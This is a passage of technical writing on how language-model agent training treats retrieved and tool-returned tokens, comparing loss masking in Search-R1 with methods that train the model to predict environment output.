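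This is compatible with the Search-R1 result because the two methods train on received tokens differently. Without its mask, Search-R1 applies the reward to retrieved text as if it were an action. *Don't Mask the Environment* trains the agent to predict what the environment returned, which is how Ortega and colleagues proposed to treat observations.

However, some received tokens are not worth predicting. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) notes that a tool's output may contain random strings and identification numbers. Surprisal would penalise a token with a probability of 0.001 ten times as heavily as one with a probability of 0.5. The study instead uses one minus the probability, which penalises the less likely token only twice as heavily, and ignores tokens that the model already predicts confidently. Received tokens therefore contribute to training, but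 under a different rule from the tokens the model generates.

The loss mask is not part of the model's input. If the model learns to treat retrieved text differently from its own, it must rely on information in the context and its activations, such as markers, style and earlier predictions. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the assistant's tokens may contribute to the low entropy they found on a model's own text.

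Even software with a complete record needs a rule for text that neither the model nor a tool produced. When a model in Search-R1 produces neither a search nor an answer, the program adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and lets the model continue. This first-person text appears within the model's reasoning, but the model didn't generate it and the search engine didn't retrieve it, so the published definition of the mask doesn't cover it.
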